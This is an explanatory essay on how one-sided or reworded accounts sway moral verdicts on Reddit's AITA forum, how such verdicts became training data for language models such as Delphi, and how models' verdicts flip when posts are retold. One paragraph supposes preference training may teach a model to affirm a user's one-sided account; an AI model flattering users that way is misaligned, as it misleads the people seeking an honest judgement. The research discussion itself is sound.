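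With 11 voters, the probability that exactly *k* of them blame Nina after reading the slanted post is C(11, *k*) × 0.45^*k* × 0.55^(11 − *k*), where C(11, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* voters out of 11. The probabilities for *k* from 6 to 11 add up to 37%, so the majority clears her about 63% of the time. With 1,000 voters, it clears her about 99.9% of the time.

The slant keeps the expected share of blame at 45%, however many people vote. More votes only reduce the random variation around that share. With 11 voters, one standard deviation is 15 percentage points, so a majority will often blame Nina by chance. With 1,000 voters it is 1.6 points, so chance is very unlikely to add the 5 points needed to reach 50%.

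Readers who saw through the slant would help, but it would take many of them to change the verdict. If 40% of voters judged as they would with the full facts, the average probability of blame would rise to 0.49, and a crowd of 1,000 would still clear Nina about 73% of the time. The majority would tend to blame her only if more than half of the voters were unaffected by the slant.

This calculation leaves out the arguments in the comments. One reader might notice that Nina never explains why Clara mentioned money, and point this out in a comment. That could do more to correct the verdict than a thousand additional votes. But the post has to contain some clue to the omission, and other people have to see the comment before they vote.

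### When voters can see other votes

Earlier votes partly determine which comments people see. In *Social influence bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested whether existing ratings influence later ones. MIT News reported in 2013 that the researchers randomly altered the ratings of 101,281 comments over five months on a news site similar to Reddit.

When the researchers raised a comment's rating, the next person to see it was 32% more likely to rate it favorably, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. Lowering a rating had no lasting effect, because although it attracted some extra negative votes, other users more than made up for them with positive ones. Herding occurred in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in economics, IT or general news.

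People on that site were rating comments about news, so the percentages may not apply to moral verdicts. But a similar effect on AITA could matter a great deal if the label comes from the top comment. A few early upvotes may attract more, and that comment's verdict could become the label even if a later comment made a better case.

Chen and colleagues showed in an experiment that other people's votes also affect moral verdicts, especially when the votes go against a person's own verdict. Participants in the minority changed their verdict or lost confidence in 27.3% of cases, compared with 7.9% for those in the majority. The researchers measured opinion on the forum by counting comments instead of upvotes, partly because upvotes tend to pile up on the winning verdict.

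In the extreme case of herding, every voter copies the first one, so a crowd of 1,000 has the judgement of a single person. It would clear Nina on her slanted post 55% of the time instead of 99.9%. If the post were fair, the chance that the crowd blames her would also fall from 99.9% to 55%. So herding makes the crowd less reliable without removing the slant, because the first voter has read the same story as everyone else.

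### Who posts and who votes

The posts are not a random sample of conflicts. Betti and colleagues suggest that men may be more willing than women to share conduct that others would condemn, which would make men look worse on the forum than they are in life. Researchers usually discard deleted posts. If narrators are more likely to delete a post when the votes go against them, the remaining posts will make narrators look better than the full set would.

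Voters are also self-selected. In *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy*, Hou, Daumé and Rudinger (2026) inferred some commenters' age and gender from those commenters' posts about their own lives. The resulting dataset has 126,716 verdicts by 18,111 commenters from 2018 to 2022. Women wrote 81% of these verdicts, and the median commenter was about 26.

Commenters were 3.2 percentage points more likely to clear a narrator of their own gender, after the researchers accounted for the topic of the post and for general differences between men and women. The effect was 5.4 points when the narrator and opponent were of different genders, and it disappeared when they were of the same gender. Commenters also slightly favored narrators close to their own age.

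In a large crowd, a bias too small to notice in any one reader can decide a close case. Nina and Clara are both women, so gender probably wouldn't affect their case. But suppose Nina had quarrelled with a brother instead, and that a crowd with equal numbers of men and women would be evenly split. If 80% of the voters were women, the effect Hou and colleagues found would raise the expected share clearing her to about 51.6%. With 1,000 independent voters, the majority would then clear her about 84% of the time.

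The actual mix of voters is unknown. The commenters in this study make up less than 1% of everyone who commented, because most commenters never post a story of their own. Even less is known about people who only upvote, since Reddit doesn't reveal who they are.

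## When a shifted verdict is a mistake

A thousand voters would almost certainly clear Nina after reading her slanted post, but blame her if they knew all the facts. The first verdict is wrong, but the voters may not have reasoned badly, since they could only judge the story they had. Philosophers have mostly discussed a simpler case, where readers get the same facts in different words or in a different order. If their verdicts still change, the problem seems to lie in moral judgement itself.

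### The argument from framing

A moral intuition, in this debate, is a moral belief that a person holds without inferring it from other beliefs. Someone who reads that Clara raised a private debt at her wedding dinner may feel at once that this was wrong. Moral intuitionists think such a belief can be justified with no argument behind it. Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, disputes this in five steps:

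1. If people's intuitions are unreliable in some circumstances, and people ought to know it, those intuitions need confirmation from other beliefs before they are justified.
2. Where framing affects intuitions, they are unreliable.
3. Framing affects moral intuitions in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know that it does.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need confirmation.

An example shows the reasoning behind the second step. A runaway trolley is heading for five workmen, and someone can pull a lever to send it down a side track, where it will kill one. People approve of pulling the lever more often when the text describes it as saving the five than when the text describes it as killing the one. Readers of either version know that pulling the lever kills one person and saves five. Whether pulling it is right does not depend on the description, so anyone whose verdict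 changes with the description must be wrong in one of the two cases.

The conclusion allows for justified moral beliefs, as long as people can support them by inference, for instance from a principle. The argument also covers only changes that make no moral difference, such as wording and order, so it doesn't apply when a narrator leaves out a morally relevant fact, such as a loan.

### How many verdicts change

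Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, accepts the first step but thinks the second is too strong. Eyesight is also fallible, yet few philosophers conclude that nobody is justified in believing what they see. Whether a person's belief is justified depends on how likely it is that the framing determined it. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested 45% as an example of a clearly unacceptable risk of error.

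To estimate the actual risk, Demaree-Cotton compared the verdicts of groups that had read different versions. In one experiment, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. Participants judged several versions of the lie, including one where the two are strangers and one where they are friends. Of those who read about the strangers first, 88% thought lying to the friend was worse, compared with 66% of those who read about the friends first. By this method, the 22-point gap means there was a 22% chance that the order determined a participant's judgement and a 78% chance that the judgement was unaffected. Across 30 statistically significant effects, the average share of unaffected judgements was 80%. Including studies that found no effect would have raised that average.

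The 22% is a minimum, because a gap between groups shows only the net change. If some participants would have moved in the opposite direction, up to 46% could have given a different answer in the other order. The same review also reports a case where a change of wording shifted the answers of philosophers and non-philosophers in opposite directions. Among non-philosophers, 19% thought "you" would be obliged to shoot one captive to save the others, compared with 53% when the person with the gun was "Jim". Among philosophers, 36% thought so for "you" and 9% for "Jim". In a sample with equal numbers from both groups, the gap would shrink to under 4 points, and the wording would seem to make almost no difference.

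A person who changes their verdict between two versions of a story is wrong about only one of them. If 22% of people would change, framing guarantees an average error rate of just 11% across the two versions, far below 45%. The actual rate could be higher, because a person can also give the same wrong verdict both times.

A later meta-analysis by McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2021), *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, covered 109 articles and 49,564 participants. All the studies compared a positive description, such as lives saved, with an equivalent negative one, such as lives lost. When different people read each version, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this reduced the effect to 0.22.

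McDonald and colleagues conclude that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests, but their estimates don't obviously support this. If people's attitudes to a case follow a bell curve and opinion is evenly divided, an effect of 0.50 would mean that roughly 60% of one group and 40% of the other give the same verdict. That is a gap of 20 points, the figure Demaree-Cotton arrived at. An effect of 0.22 would give a gap of about 9 points. The two sides disagree more about how much error is too much than about the size of the effect. McDonald and colleagues argue that even a modest risk may be too high when a moral mistake could end a friendship. Some of the same researchers had already argued, in *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?* (McDonald, Yin and colleagues, 2019), that framing would be a problem even if it changed only a minority of judgements.

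The meta-analysis also relies heavily on one scenario, in which participants choose between two responses to a disease expected to kill 600 people. About 85% of the effects it sorted by scenario came from this problem or a variant of it. In the original study, 72% favored a program when they read that it would save 200 people, but only 22% favored it when they read that 400 would die. Demaree-Cotton left the original study out because it asked people what they would choose, not what was morally right.

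Some verdicts change even when the telling stays the same. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people rate six life-and-death dilemmas twice, about a week apart, with only the characters' names changed. On average, 49% of the ratings changed and 14% crossed to the other side of the scale. Only about 19% of these reversals came from participants who reported changing their minds after thought or discussion, so reflection explained few of them.

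*Moral framing effects within subjects* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2021) argues that to find out how many individuals framing affects, researchers need experiments in which the same person judges both versions of a story. Its own results strengthened the case against some moral judgements. But a person who gives two different verdicts may not be responding to the framing, so researchers also need to know how often verdicts change when people read an identical text twice. Similarly, a language model's flip rate, the share of cases in which a changed text or prompt produces a different verdict, should be compared with how often its verdict changes when the text and prompt stay the same.

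These numbers also probably don't apply to moral beliefs in general. Hermann (2017) criticizes the inference that if the overall error rate is high, every moral belief needs to be confirmed. Demaree-Cotton points out that framing influences strongly held attitudes less, and that most of the studies used strange dilemmas with no clear answer. AITA's conflicts are more familiar but often closely balanced, so framing probably matters more there than in most everyday cases.

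### When the choice of words is evidence

All of these estimates assume that both versions give readers the same information. Sher and McKenzie argue in *Framing Effects and Rationality* that this is often false. "The cup is a quarter full" and "the cup is three-quarters empty" are logically equivalent, but besides the water level, a listener learns which description the speaker chose and can ask why.

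Let C be some fact that the listener cares about, and let "A" and "B" be the two descriptions. If speakers choose "A" more often when C is true than when it is false, then

P(C | the speaker says "A") > P(C | the speaker says "B").

Two descriptions are information equivalent only if a speaker's choice between them reveals nothing relevant to the decision. When the choice does reveal something relevant, Sher and McKenzie call it information leakage. They think that responding differently to two descriptions is irrational only if the descriptions are information equivalent.

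In one experiment, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and the rest white, and others had a die with five black sides. When black came up three times, 83% of those with one black side mentioned the black rolls, compared with 36% of those with five. Suppose a listener thinks the two dice are equally likely, and that everyone else mentioned the white rolls. If she hears "black three out of six times", she should put the probability that the die has only one black side at 0.83 / (0.83 + 0.36), or 70%. If she hears "white three out of six times", the probability should be 0.17 / (0.17 + 0.64), or 21%. The two descriptions are logically equivalent but justify very different beliefs.

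In another experiment, participants read about a research team that was either brilliant or incompetent, with the same success rate in both cases. They were much more likely to describe the brilliant team by its successes and the incompetent one by its failures. A manager who thinks better of a team after hearing its success rate instead of its failure rate may therefore be responding sensibly.

The evidence is weaker for the disease problem. When participants described its options in their own way, 81% of those who preferred the certain outcome wrote of lives "saved", compared with 48% of those who preferred the gamble. This suggests that wording can reveal a speaker's preference, but Sher and McKenzie consider the evidence too thin to draw a conclusion. McDonald and colleagues reply that the defence has to be made case by case, and that any framing effect between truly equivalent versions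 still shows unreliability.

Wording also matters to a moral verdict because it can reveal the writer's opinion. Many readers treat a label such as "victim" as information, as Flusberg and colleagues argue. How much weight the writer's opinion deserves depends on the writer's knowledge and motives. A wedding guest may write "an argument started" because they didn't see Nina start it, but if Nina did start it, she has a motive to use the same phrase.

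A voter might begin by thinking it equally likely that Nina was or wasn't at fault. If guests use the phrase half as often when Nina was at fault, reading it in a guest's account should lower the voter's probability of fault to 33%. If guilty narrators use it one and a half times as often as innocent ones, reading it in Nina's own account should raise the probability to 60%. If guilty and innocent narrators use it equally often, reading it in her account shouldn't change the probability. A voter who becomes more lenient whenever the grammar is soft, regardless of who wrote the account, isn't drawing a sensible inference from the choice of words.

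### Detail and the satisfying story

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum gives a different reason to welcome the influence of how a story is told. In her essay collection *Love's Knowledge* (1990), she argues that moral knowledge includes the ability to perceive a particular situation fully, not just to apply principles to it. One of her examples is a scene in Henry James's novel *The Golden Bowl* in which a father and his married daughter come to accept that they must part. Even an accurate summary of their decision would lose the tact and attention they show each other, which Nussbaum considers part of what makes their conduct good.

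If she is right, a bare list of facts isn't automatically the fairest basis for a verdict. The neutral account of the wedding dinner doesn't mention whether Clara whispered her question or called it across the table. Including that detail would give readers a better reason to blame or excuse her. Detail can also help readers see why a fact they already had matters. They may pass over "in front of the other guests" until a fuller account makes them imagine being asked for money while everyone listens.

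Nussbaum also thinks readers of novels can see clearly because the events are not part of their own lives, so jealousy and self-interest don't distort their view. AITA voters have that advantage too. But James had nothing to gain from the reader's opinion of his characters, while Nina chooses details to get a favorable verdict. Voters who see one sister vividly can easily overlook the other.

In *Narrative Explanation* (2003), David Velleman explains why readers may not notice the mistake. He argues that a sequence of events becomes a story by arousing feelings and then resolving them. In an example from Aristotle, a man murders Mitys and later dies when a statue of Mitys falls on him. The ending feels right, although the murder didn't cause the statue to fall. Velleman warns that an audience can mistake this sense of completion for an understanding of why the events happened.

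Suppose Clara ends her post by saying that Nina's car broke down on the way home. Some readers would feel Nina got what she deserved, but the breakdown isn't evidence of who was at fault at dinner. A coherent story is harder to assess, since its events may fit together because it is true or because the narrator left out whatever didn't fit.

### A test for changed verdicts

These arguments are compatible if we ask how a telling affects the reader's evidence. Evidence here means anything that bears on what happened, including who is speaking and what their choice of words reveals.

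Researchers who make a content-preserving change try to retell a story without altering any morally relevant fact. If they succeed and a reader reverses her verdict, at least one of her two verdicts is mistaken. The mistaken one may be the first, because, as Nussbaum's view suggests, the second version may have made her notice something she had overlooked. In a finely balanced case, she may be wrong only in her confidence, because the evidence never clearly favored either verdict.

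The way a story is told can also supply evidence, and then a changed verdict may be right. But it can still be a mistake if the reader believes a narrator she has reason to doubt or overreacts to a weak clue, for example by becoming certain when the clue should only raise her confidence from 50% to 60%.

When a narrator hides evidence, a reader's verdict may be reasonable given the account and still wrong about the event. If the reader had no way to suspect the omission and was no more confident than a one-sided account justifies, she made no error of reasoning, and the narrator is mainly at fault.

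To apply the test, a reader can ask what she learned from one version that she couldn't have learned from the other. A fact such as "She promised to repay it by June" is an answer, but "It sounded worse" counts only if the reader can explain why this writer's choice of words is informative.

The table applies the test to four retellings of the wedding dinner, compared with the neutral account.

| Retelling | Effect on the evidence | What a changed verdict would mean |
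|---|---|---|
| Soft grammar, with Nina called "the victim" | Same events, but the wording may reveal the writer's view | A mistake, unless the reader has good reason to learn from that view |
| Loan moved to the end | None, because the dates are still there | At least one verdict is mistaken |
| Nina's full account | Adds her shame and her reason for leaving | Possibly right, if readers have reason to believe her |
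| Nina's post without the loan | Hides the debt and the broken promise | Possibly reasonable on the account, but wrong about the dinner |

The same telling can supply some evidence and hide other evidence. Nina's full account adds her motives but leaves out Clara's. Switching from "I" to "she" would also hide her stake in the verdict, so readers might reasonably trust the account more than it deserves. Demaree-Cotton similarly argues that replacing "Jim" with "you" in a dilemma may be morally relevant, because readers know a good deal about their own motives and abilities and almost nothing about Jim's.

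The test is also harder for experimenters to apply than for readers. When a computer assigns the wording at random, the wording carries no real information about the event. But participants usually don't know this, and may draw an inference from the wording that would be sensible in ordinary conversation. Their verdict then rests on a false clue, so a difference between two groups' verdicts can't show whether they reasoned badly.

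### Without moral facts

Much of the test for whether a verdict is mistaken needs only ordinary facts, so we can apply it without assuming that there are moral facts. Whether Nina borrowed $2,000 doesn't depend on anyone's moral outlook. If a voter would change her verdict on learning of the loan, she has judged a different event from the one that took place. Verdicts that change while the evidence stays the same are a harder case.

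A moral relativist thinks that moral claims are true or false only relative to a standard, such as a person's or a culture's. She can still accept the test if she keeps the standard fixed. If a voter whose standard forbids embarrassing a guest over a private debt condemns Clara when the loan comes last and clears her when it comes first, one of those verdicts is wrong by that standard, unless the standard makes blame depend on the order of sentences. Few people would accept a standard that did. Only a relativist who thinks that whatever a person judges at a given moment is right for her at that moment would have to reject the test, and on that view nobody could ever make a moral mistake.

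Expressivists think that moral claims express attitudes, such as disapproval, instead of describing moral facts. These attitudes differ from tastes because, as Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong observe, people expect a reason when someone reverses a moral view but don't criticize a diner for ordering pasta one day and pizza the next. Their claim that incompatible judgements can't both be correct uses a sense of "correct" that also suits quasi-realists, expressivists who try to explain talk of moral truth without assuming independent moral facts. An expressivist could therefore call a verdict mistaken if the person would give it up on realizing that only the wording had produced it.

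Some evidence suggests that people hold themselves to this requirement. In the main experiment of *Fallible but improvable* (2026), 1,313 participants rated five pairs of morally equivalent cases on a six-point scale. At first, they gave different ratings to the two cases in 62% of pairs. When they judged the cases again, they removed the inconsistency completely in 46% of those pairs. They did so more often when both cases appeared on one screen (52%) than when they appeared separately (38%). But 30% of the inconsistencies stayed the same, and participants left some unresolved even after acknowledging them.

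Comparing cases can also reverse a verdict. In *Moral preference reversals*, participants who rated two acts separately thought it worse to kill one person directly to save many than to kill one indirectly to save a few. When they saw the acts together, they reversed the order. The two acts were different, so this isn't the same as judging one dinner twice. But it is a problem for an expressivist who defines a mistake as any verdict a person would give up on reflection, because what people would give up may depend on which cases they are considering when they reflect.

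## How forum verdicts became training data

Around 2020, computer scientists began using AITA to teach language models how ordinary people judge everyday conduct. They used supervised learning, which adjusts a model until it gives a high probability to the label paired with each input in a dataset. They had to decide how much of each post to keep and whose judgement to use as the label.

### Four datasets

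*Scruples* (Lourie, Le Bras and Choi, 2020) kept the title and full text of each post and counted the verdicts in the comments. *Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) used only the titles and ignored the votes. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) used full posts in one part of its ETHICS dataset, but only those on which nearly all voters agreed. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) then combined existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank and trained Delphi on it.

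| Dataset | Material from AITA | Who supplied the labels | Treatment of disagreement | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scruples | Titles and full posts | AITA commenters | Keeps a count for each verdict | 32,766 posts with 626,714 verdicts |
| Social Chemistry 101 | Titles, rewritten as phrases | Crowd workers | Allows conflicting rules for one title | 292,000 rules for 104,000 situations, 30,000 of them from AITA |
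| ETHICS (commonsense part) | Full posts | AITA voters | Drops posts with less than 95% agreement | About 11,000 posts, plus 10,000 short scenarios by crowd workers |
| Commonsense Norm Bank | Mostly short phrases, taken from other datasets | Mostly crowd workers | Varies with the original dataset | 1.7 million judgements |

Lourie and colleagues took each post's original text from the copy a bot leaves in the comments, because a narrator's later edits can give the verdict away. They counted each direct reply to the post as one vote, regardless of upvotes. The median post had only eight votes.

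The dataset records NTA ("not the asshole") as "other is wrong", although the verdict is ambiguous. In one post, the narrator shuts the door on a salesperson before he can speak. All seven voters cleared the narrator, so the dataset lists the salesperson as in the wrong, although he had only knocked.

Social Chemistry 101 shortened the posts much more. If Nina's title were "AITA for leaving my sister's wedding before the speeches?", the dataset would contain only "leaving my sister's wedding before the speeches". A crowd worker would read that phrase and write one to five rules of thumb, perhaps including "It's rude to leave a wedding early". Clara's title might become "asking my sister to repay a loan", and another worker might write "You should pay back money you owe". Both rules are sensible, but neither worker could know that the two phrases describe the same dinner. Shortening a post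 this way removes most of the facts but keeps the narrator's choice of which act to ask about.

Forbes and colleagues wanted to capture conflicting norms. For a real title about uninviting a friend from a wedding, workers wrote one rule that it is reasonable to withdraw the invitation and another that it is tacky. Such disagreement is about which norm applies, since the workers had almost no facts to disagree about.

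For ETHICS, Hendrycks and colleagues added up the upvotes behind each verdict. They kept posts with at least 100 votes and 95% agreement, then balanced the numbers of "wrong" and "not wrong" labels. They wanted clear cases, but a persuasive narrator can also produce high agreement. If Nina's post without the loan convinced 97% of voters, it would pass the filter, while a fuller account that divided voters would be excluded. Upvotes also tend to go to the verdict that is already winning, so 95% of the votes may not mean that 95% of readers would have agreed independently.

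*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of the Norm Bank, 1.5 million judgements, came from Social Chemistry 101. If AITA titles received a typical number of judgements, roughly 430,000 of these started from titles on the forum. Another 21,000 judgements came from ETHICS. That number matches the size of the dataset's whole commonsense part, so about half of them are probably based on the forum's own votes.

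### Learning the verdict on a story

Let *e* be an event, *s* a story about it and *v* a verdict. A dataset consists of pairs of stories and verdicts, from (*s*₁, *v*₁) to (*s*ₙ, *v*ₙ). As Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, explain, training a model *p* on such pairs usually means minimizing

−Σ log *p*(*v*ᵢ | *s*ᵢ).

This sum grows when the model gives a low probability to the verdicts in the dataset. With enough data, the best possible model gives P(*v* | *s*), the probability that people who read story *s* reach verdict *v*. The event doesn't appear in the formula because the dataset contains no independent record of it.

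Suppose Nina posts her account without mentioning the loan, and 80% of voters blame Clara. Clara then posts her own account, and 75% of voters blame Nina. In each case, the remaining voters blame the narrator. Both posts get the label NTA, which Scruples would record as "other is wrong". The dataset would then have Clara at fault in one post and Nina at fault in the other, for the same dinner. Both labels correctly report how people voted on the story they read. A model that predicts both labels would be scored as fully correct, even though its two predictions contradict each other about who was at fault.

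Averaging over the stories doesn't solve the problem. Voters know the event only through the story, so

P(*v* | *e*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *e*) P(*v* | *s*).

If each sister is equally likely to post, the probability that a voter blames Clara is 0.5 × 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 52.5%. If the chance that Nina posts instead of Clara is 90%, it rises to 74.5%, even though Clara has done nothing different. Usually only one party posts, so the dataset contains one of the two labels and no sign that the other was possible.

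Testing the model on new posts won't reveal the problem either, because those labels also come from people who read one side. A model that is misled whenever the voters were misled would score perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues state the assumption behind their own labels: "all essential prediction-relevant information is contained in the scenario text". That is doubtful for an account by someone who wants to be cleared, though it may be true of a short scenario that a crowd worker made up.

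A model could learn to notice suspicious gaps in a story, as careful commenters do, but training on votes rewards this only when enough voters noticed the gap too. Still, some users need to know how likely a verdict is given a story. If Nina wants to know how AITA would react to her draft, a model that predicts the crowd's mistakes is more useful than one that corrects them. The prediction misleads her if she treats it as a finding about the dinner itself.

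Agreement among voters doesn't guarantee that a model has learned to use the morally relevant parts of a story. Hendrycks and colleagues trained a small language model on ETHICS and gave it a sentence in which the narrator advises a woman to be sterilized "to improve the gene pool". Changing only the woman's name, from Lauren to Ruth, lowered the model's probability that this was clearly wrong from 55% to 46%, moving the verdict across the halfway mark.

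### Predicting who will disagree

Because a single label hides dissent, Lourie and colleagues trained models to predict how the votes would split.

An ordinary classifier gives one probability for each verdict, so a 50% probability of blame could reflect either uncertainty about how people will vote or a confident prediction that they will divide evenly. Lourie and colleagues distinguished these cases with a Dirichlet-multinomial model, which gives each verdict a positive number α instead. The expected share of votes for a verdict is its α divided by the sum of all the αs, and a larger sum means the predicted split is more certain.

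With only two verdicts, αs of 1 and 1 give each an expected share of 50%, and so do αs of 50 and 50. But the chance that eight voters all agree is 22% with the first pair and 1% with the second.

The models of the time did poorly on full posts. Lourie and colleagues scored them by cross-entropy, which penalizes a model for giving a low probability to verdicts that people chose. The best model scored 1.03 on the development posts, and they estimated that a model that perfectly predicted how the votes split would score 0.74. A model that ignored the posts and always gave the overall shares of the five verdicts would score about 1.13, if those shares hold for the average post. The best model therefore achieved only about a quarter of the possible improvement over ignoring the posts.

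Training the same model on the full split of verdicts, instead of only the majority verdict, improved its score slightly, from 1.04 to 1.03 (lower is better). Models did far better on a companion set of 10,000 pairs of short actions taken from titles, where crowd workers had chosen the less ethical action in each pair. The best model came close to human performance on this set. Lourie and colleagues suggest that the models struggled mainly with complex narratives, and less with basic moral judgements.

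ETHICS also has about 1,000 disputed posts, in which each side got 40% to 60% of the votes. Hendrycks and colleagues set these aside to test whether a model's uncertainty could be used to identify disputed posts. Given one disputed and one clear post, the best model was more uncertain about the disputed one 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Even a perfect prediction of how verdicts split would show only how much readers of the same account disagree, and those readers may all be missing the same fact.

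Another approach is to predict how individuals judge. *Towards Explaining Subjective Ground of Individuals on Social Media* (2022) studied the 30 people who had commented most on the AITA posts in Social Chemistry 101. Its model receives a situation, comments by one of these people and five rules of thumb that might explain that person's view. Most situations had rules supporting only one side, so the researchers created opposing rules by reversing the judgement words. Modelling individuals preserves who disagreed and on what principle, which a crowd verdict loses. But 30 unusually active commenters may not resemble other voters, and they too had read only the narrator's side.

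### Delphi and its critics

The Allen Institute for AI put Delphi online in October 2021, and the public sent it more than four million queries. According to Carnegie Council's *Money Can't Buy You Morality*, visitors easily got it to produce racist, sexist and pro-genocidal answers, and a disclaimer appeared on the website within days. But Delphi matched the crowd workers' labels on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples it hadn't seen before. GPT-4, a later general-purpose model, matched 79.5% without being shown any examples.

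Talat and colleagues argue that no level of accuracy would make such a model safe. They object that it treats a snippet of text as if it were the situation itself, when nobody knows in advance which missing context matters. They also dispute Jiang and colleagues' description of Delphi as a model of descriptive ethics, which reports what people think, because an answer such as "It's wrong" tells the user what to do. Talat and colleagues concede that describing a population's views might be useful, but say researchers would then have to show how the method compares with surveys and other established methods.

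They also reject averaging as a route to moral truth. The average of many guesses at an ox's weight can be very accurate because the ox has a weight that someone can check. Moral opinions have no such check, and a majority can share a prejudice, as with hostility towards Roma people in parts of Europe. Societies have corrected prejudices through dissent and debate, but a model that outputs the average leaves no one to argue with. The crowd workers whose judgements it averages also have no control over how it applies them to new cases.

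The revised version of Jiang and colleagues' original paper has a section on counterarguments, which discusses whether generating moral judgements reinforces norms. Their 2025 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence* presents Delphi more modestly, as a system that predicts the judgements of US participants. It says that most of the crowd workers were educated and white, and that publishing the workers' judgements doesn't mean endorsing them.

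In the 2025 paper, Jiang and colleagues also defend learning from examples. The philosopher John Rawls proposed in 1951 that studying many people's judgements could reveal the patterns behind them, and later added that principles of justice must correct those patterns. The researchers tried both parts of this idea. They first tested Delphi on about 8,000 statements that a particular group has a particular human right. Its answers contradicted 1.3% of the statements, most often those about poor and homeless people. After the researchers added training examples about social justice, the figure fell to 0.7%. Another version combines Delphi's judgements with ten explicit moral principles and selects the verdict with the fewest contradictions.

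This is a reasonable answer to the worry about shared prejudice, although it leaves open who chooses the principles. It does less to address the difference between describing and prescribing, because a user who reads "It's wrong" doesn't see the qualifications in the paper. It also can't supply missing facts. When Jiang and colleagues added context to simple situations, Delphi's judgements moved in the same direction as people's. That is good evidence that Delphi uses context in the text, but Delphi couldn't take into account a loan that Nina never mentions.

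Talat and colleagues' conclusion is still too sweeping. Jiang and colleagues also used Delphi to help detect hate speech, and such a tool can be useful even if no one treats its output as moral authority. The danger depends heavily on whether people can see and challenge decisions based on it.

### Three routes into current models

Delphi and the models in the 2020 papers are now mainly of historical interest. Researchers today use AITA posts mostly to test general-purpose models, as van Nuenen and Sachdeva did when they varied how a narrator presents a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues intended ETHICS for testing from the start and considered it too small to teach a model ethics. But forum verdicts can still influence a current model during training in three ways.

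A developer can train a model directly on labelled moral datasets such as Scruples or the Norm Bank, as researchers did with Delphi. The leading AI companies don't publish complete lists of their training data, so outsiders can't tell whether they train on these datasets. If they do, their models' good scores on the same datasets would be weak evidence of moral judgement.

**General pretraining.** A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. In an AITA thread the comments follow the post, so a model that learns to continue the thread also learns which verdicts tend to follow which stories. It may have memorized the verdicts on some posts that researchers now use as tests. Newer collections may include posts that AI models wrote.

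Reddit announced agreements in 2024 to license its content to Google and OpenAI, and has sued other companies for taking it without permission. *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a judge found Anthropic, the developer of Claude, bound by Reddit's user agreement. The September 2026 ruling was about which court should hear the case and doesn't establish what Anthropic used for training.

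A second lawsuit accuses SerpApi, a data-scraping company, and Perplexity, an AI company, of wrongly obtaining Reddit posts from Google's search results. MediaPost's *Reddit Can Proceed With Scraping Claims Against Perplexity, SerpApi* (2026) reports that a judge has allowed the case to proceed. SerpApi allegedly sold the content to Perplexity for training AI models, according to Law360's *Reddit AI Data Scraping Case Mostly Survives Dismissal*. Critics think Reddit is claiming too much control over public text, and Techdirt's *Reddit’s ‘AI Scraping’ Lawsuit Is An Attack On The Open Internet* (2025) describes such cases as attempts to set up toll booths.

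The agreements and lawsuits show that Reddit's text is valuable to AI companies, but not how much of any model's training data came from AITA or how much those posts affected the model's moral judgements. The narrators generally had no say in whether their posts were used. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, acknowledge that they didn't notify the people whose posts they collected.

**Preference ratings.** After pretraining, developers commonly ask people to compare a model's answers, then train the model to give the kind of answers these raters prefer. The ratings need not involve Reddit, but a rater who reads a user's account of a quarrel sees only one side, as an AITA voter does, and may prefer an answer that affirms the user. Companies rarely publish these ratings, so little is known about how often they concern personal conflicts.

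If a current model clears Nina, perhaps only its developer could trace that verdict to its training, and even the developer might not be able to. But anyone can give the model Clara's account and see whether it clears Clara too.

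## How models judge retold stories

Clara's and Nina's accounts differ in both facts and wording, so a model that judges them differently could be responding to either. A narrower test keeps the narrator and the conflict the same and changes only how the narrator tells the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran this test on thousands of AITA posts.

### Eleven ways to retell a post

The researchers collected 2,939 posts from January to March 2025, recent enough that the models had probably seen few of them in training. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then rewrote each post in 11 ways. Three rewrites were trivial edits, six inserted a sentence meant to push the verdict one way, and two retold the whole post from what the researchers call a different point of view.

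| Rewrite | How it might look in Nina's post | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add an irrelevant sentence | "The restaurant had just reopened." | 8.1% |
| Remove a background sentence | A description of the venue disappears | 7.9% |
| Change a trivial detail | The dinner becomes a lunch | 6.9% |
| Admit a pattern | "This isn't the first family event I've walked out of." | 12.1% |
| Say that others blame the narrator | "My friends all think I overreacted." | 11.6% |
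| Express guilt | "I feel I handled this badly." | 10.5% |
| Claim innocence | "I don't believe I did anything wrong." | 11.0% |
| Accuse the other party of a pattern | "Clara always does this kind of thing." | 10.6% |
| Say that others support the narrator | "Everyone I've told thinks I was right." | 9.1% |
| Remove forum language | "AITA for leaving?" becomes "Am I at fault for leaving?" | 21.3% |
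| Retell in the third person | "The main person went home before the speeches." | 27.3% |

Two people checked 100 of the rewrites. Both thought every one preserved the core conflict, but one noticed unintended changes in 19 and the other in 8. The six inserted sentences were not meant to preserve the content. If Nina admits that she often walks out of family events, for example, readers learn something new, so a changed verdict may be right.

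Four models judged every version: GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. They chose one of five verdicts and then explained it in a paragraph. Each model also judged the original post three times, and the researchers took its most common verdict as the baseline. Any other verdict on a rewritten version counted as a flip. Of about 129,000 judgements, 12.4% were flips. In 58% of those flips, the model went from clearing the narrator to blaming them or the reverse.

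### Flips and random variation

A model can give different verdicts on the same post because its word choice is partly random. The last column of this table shows how often that happened.

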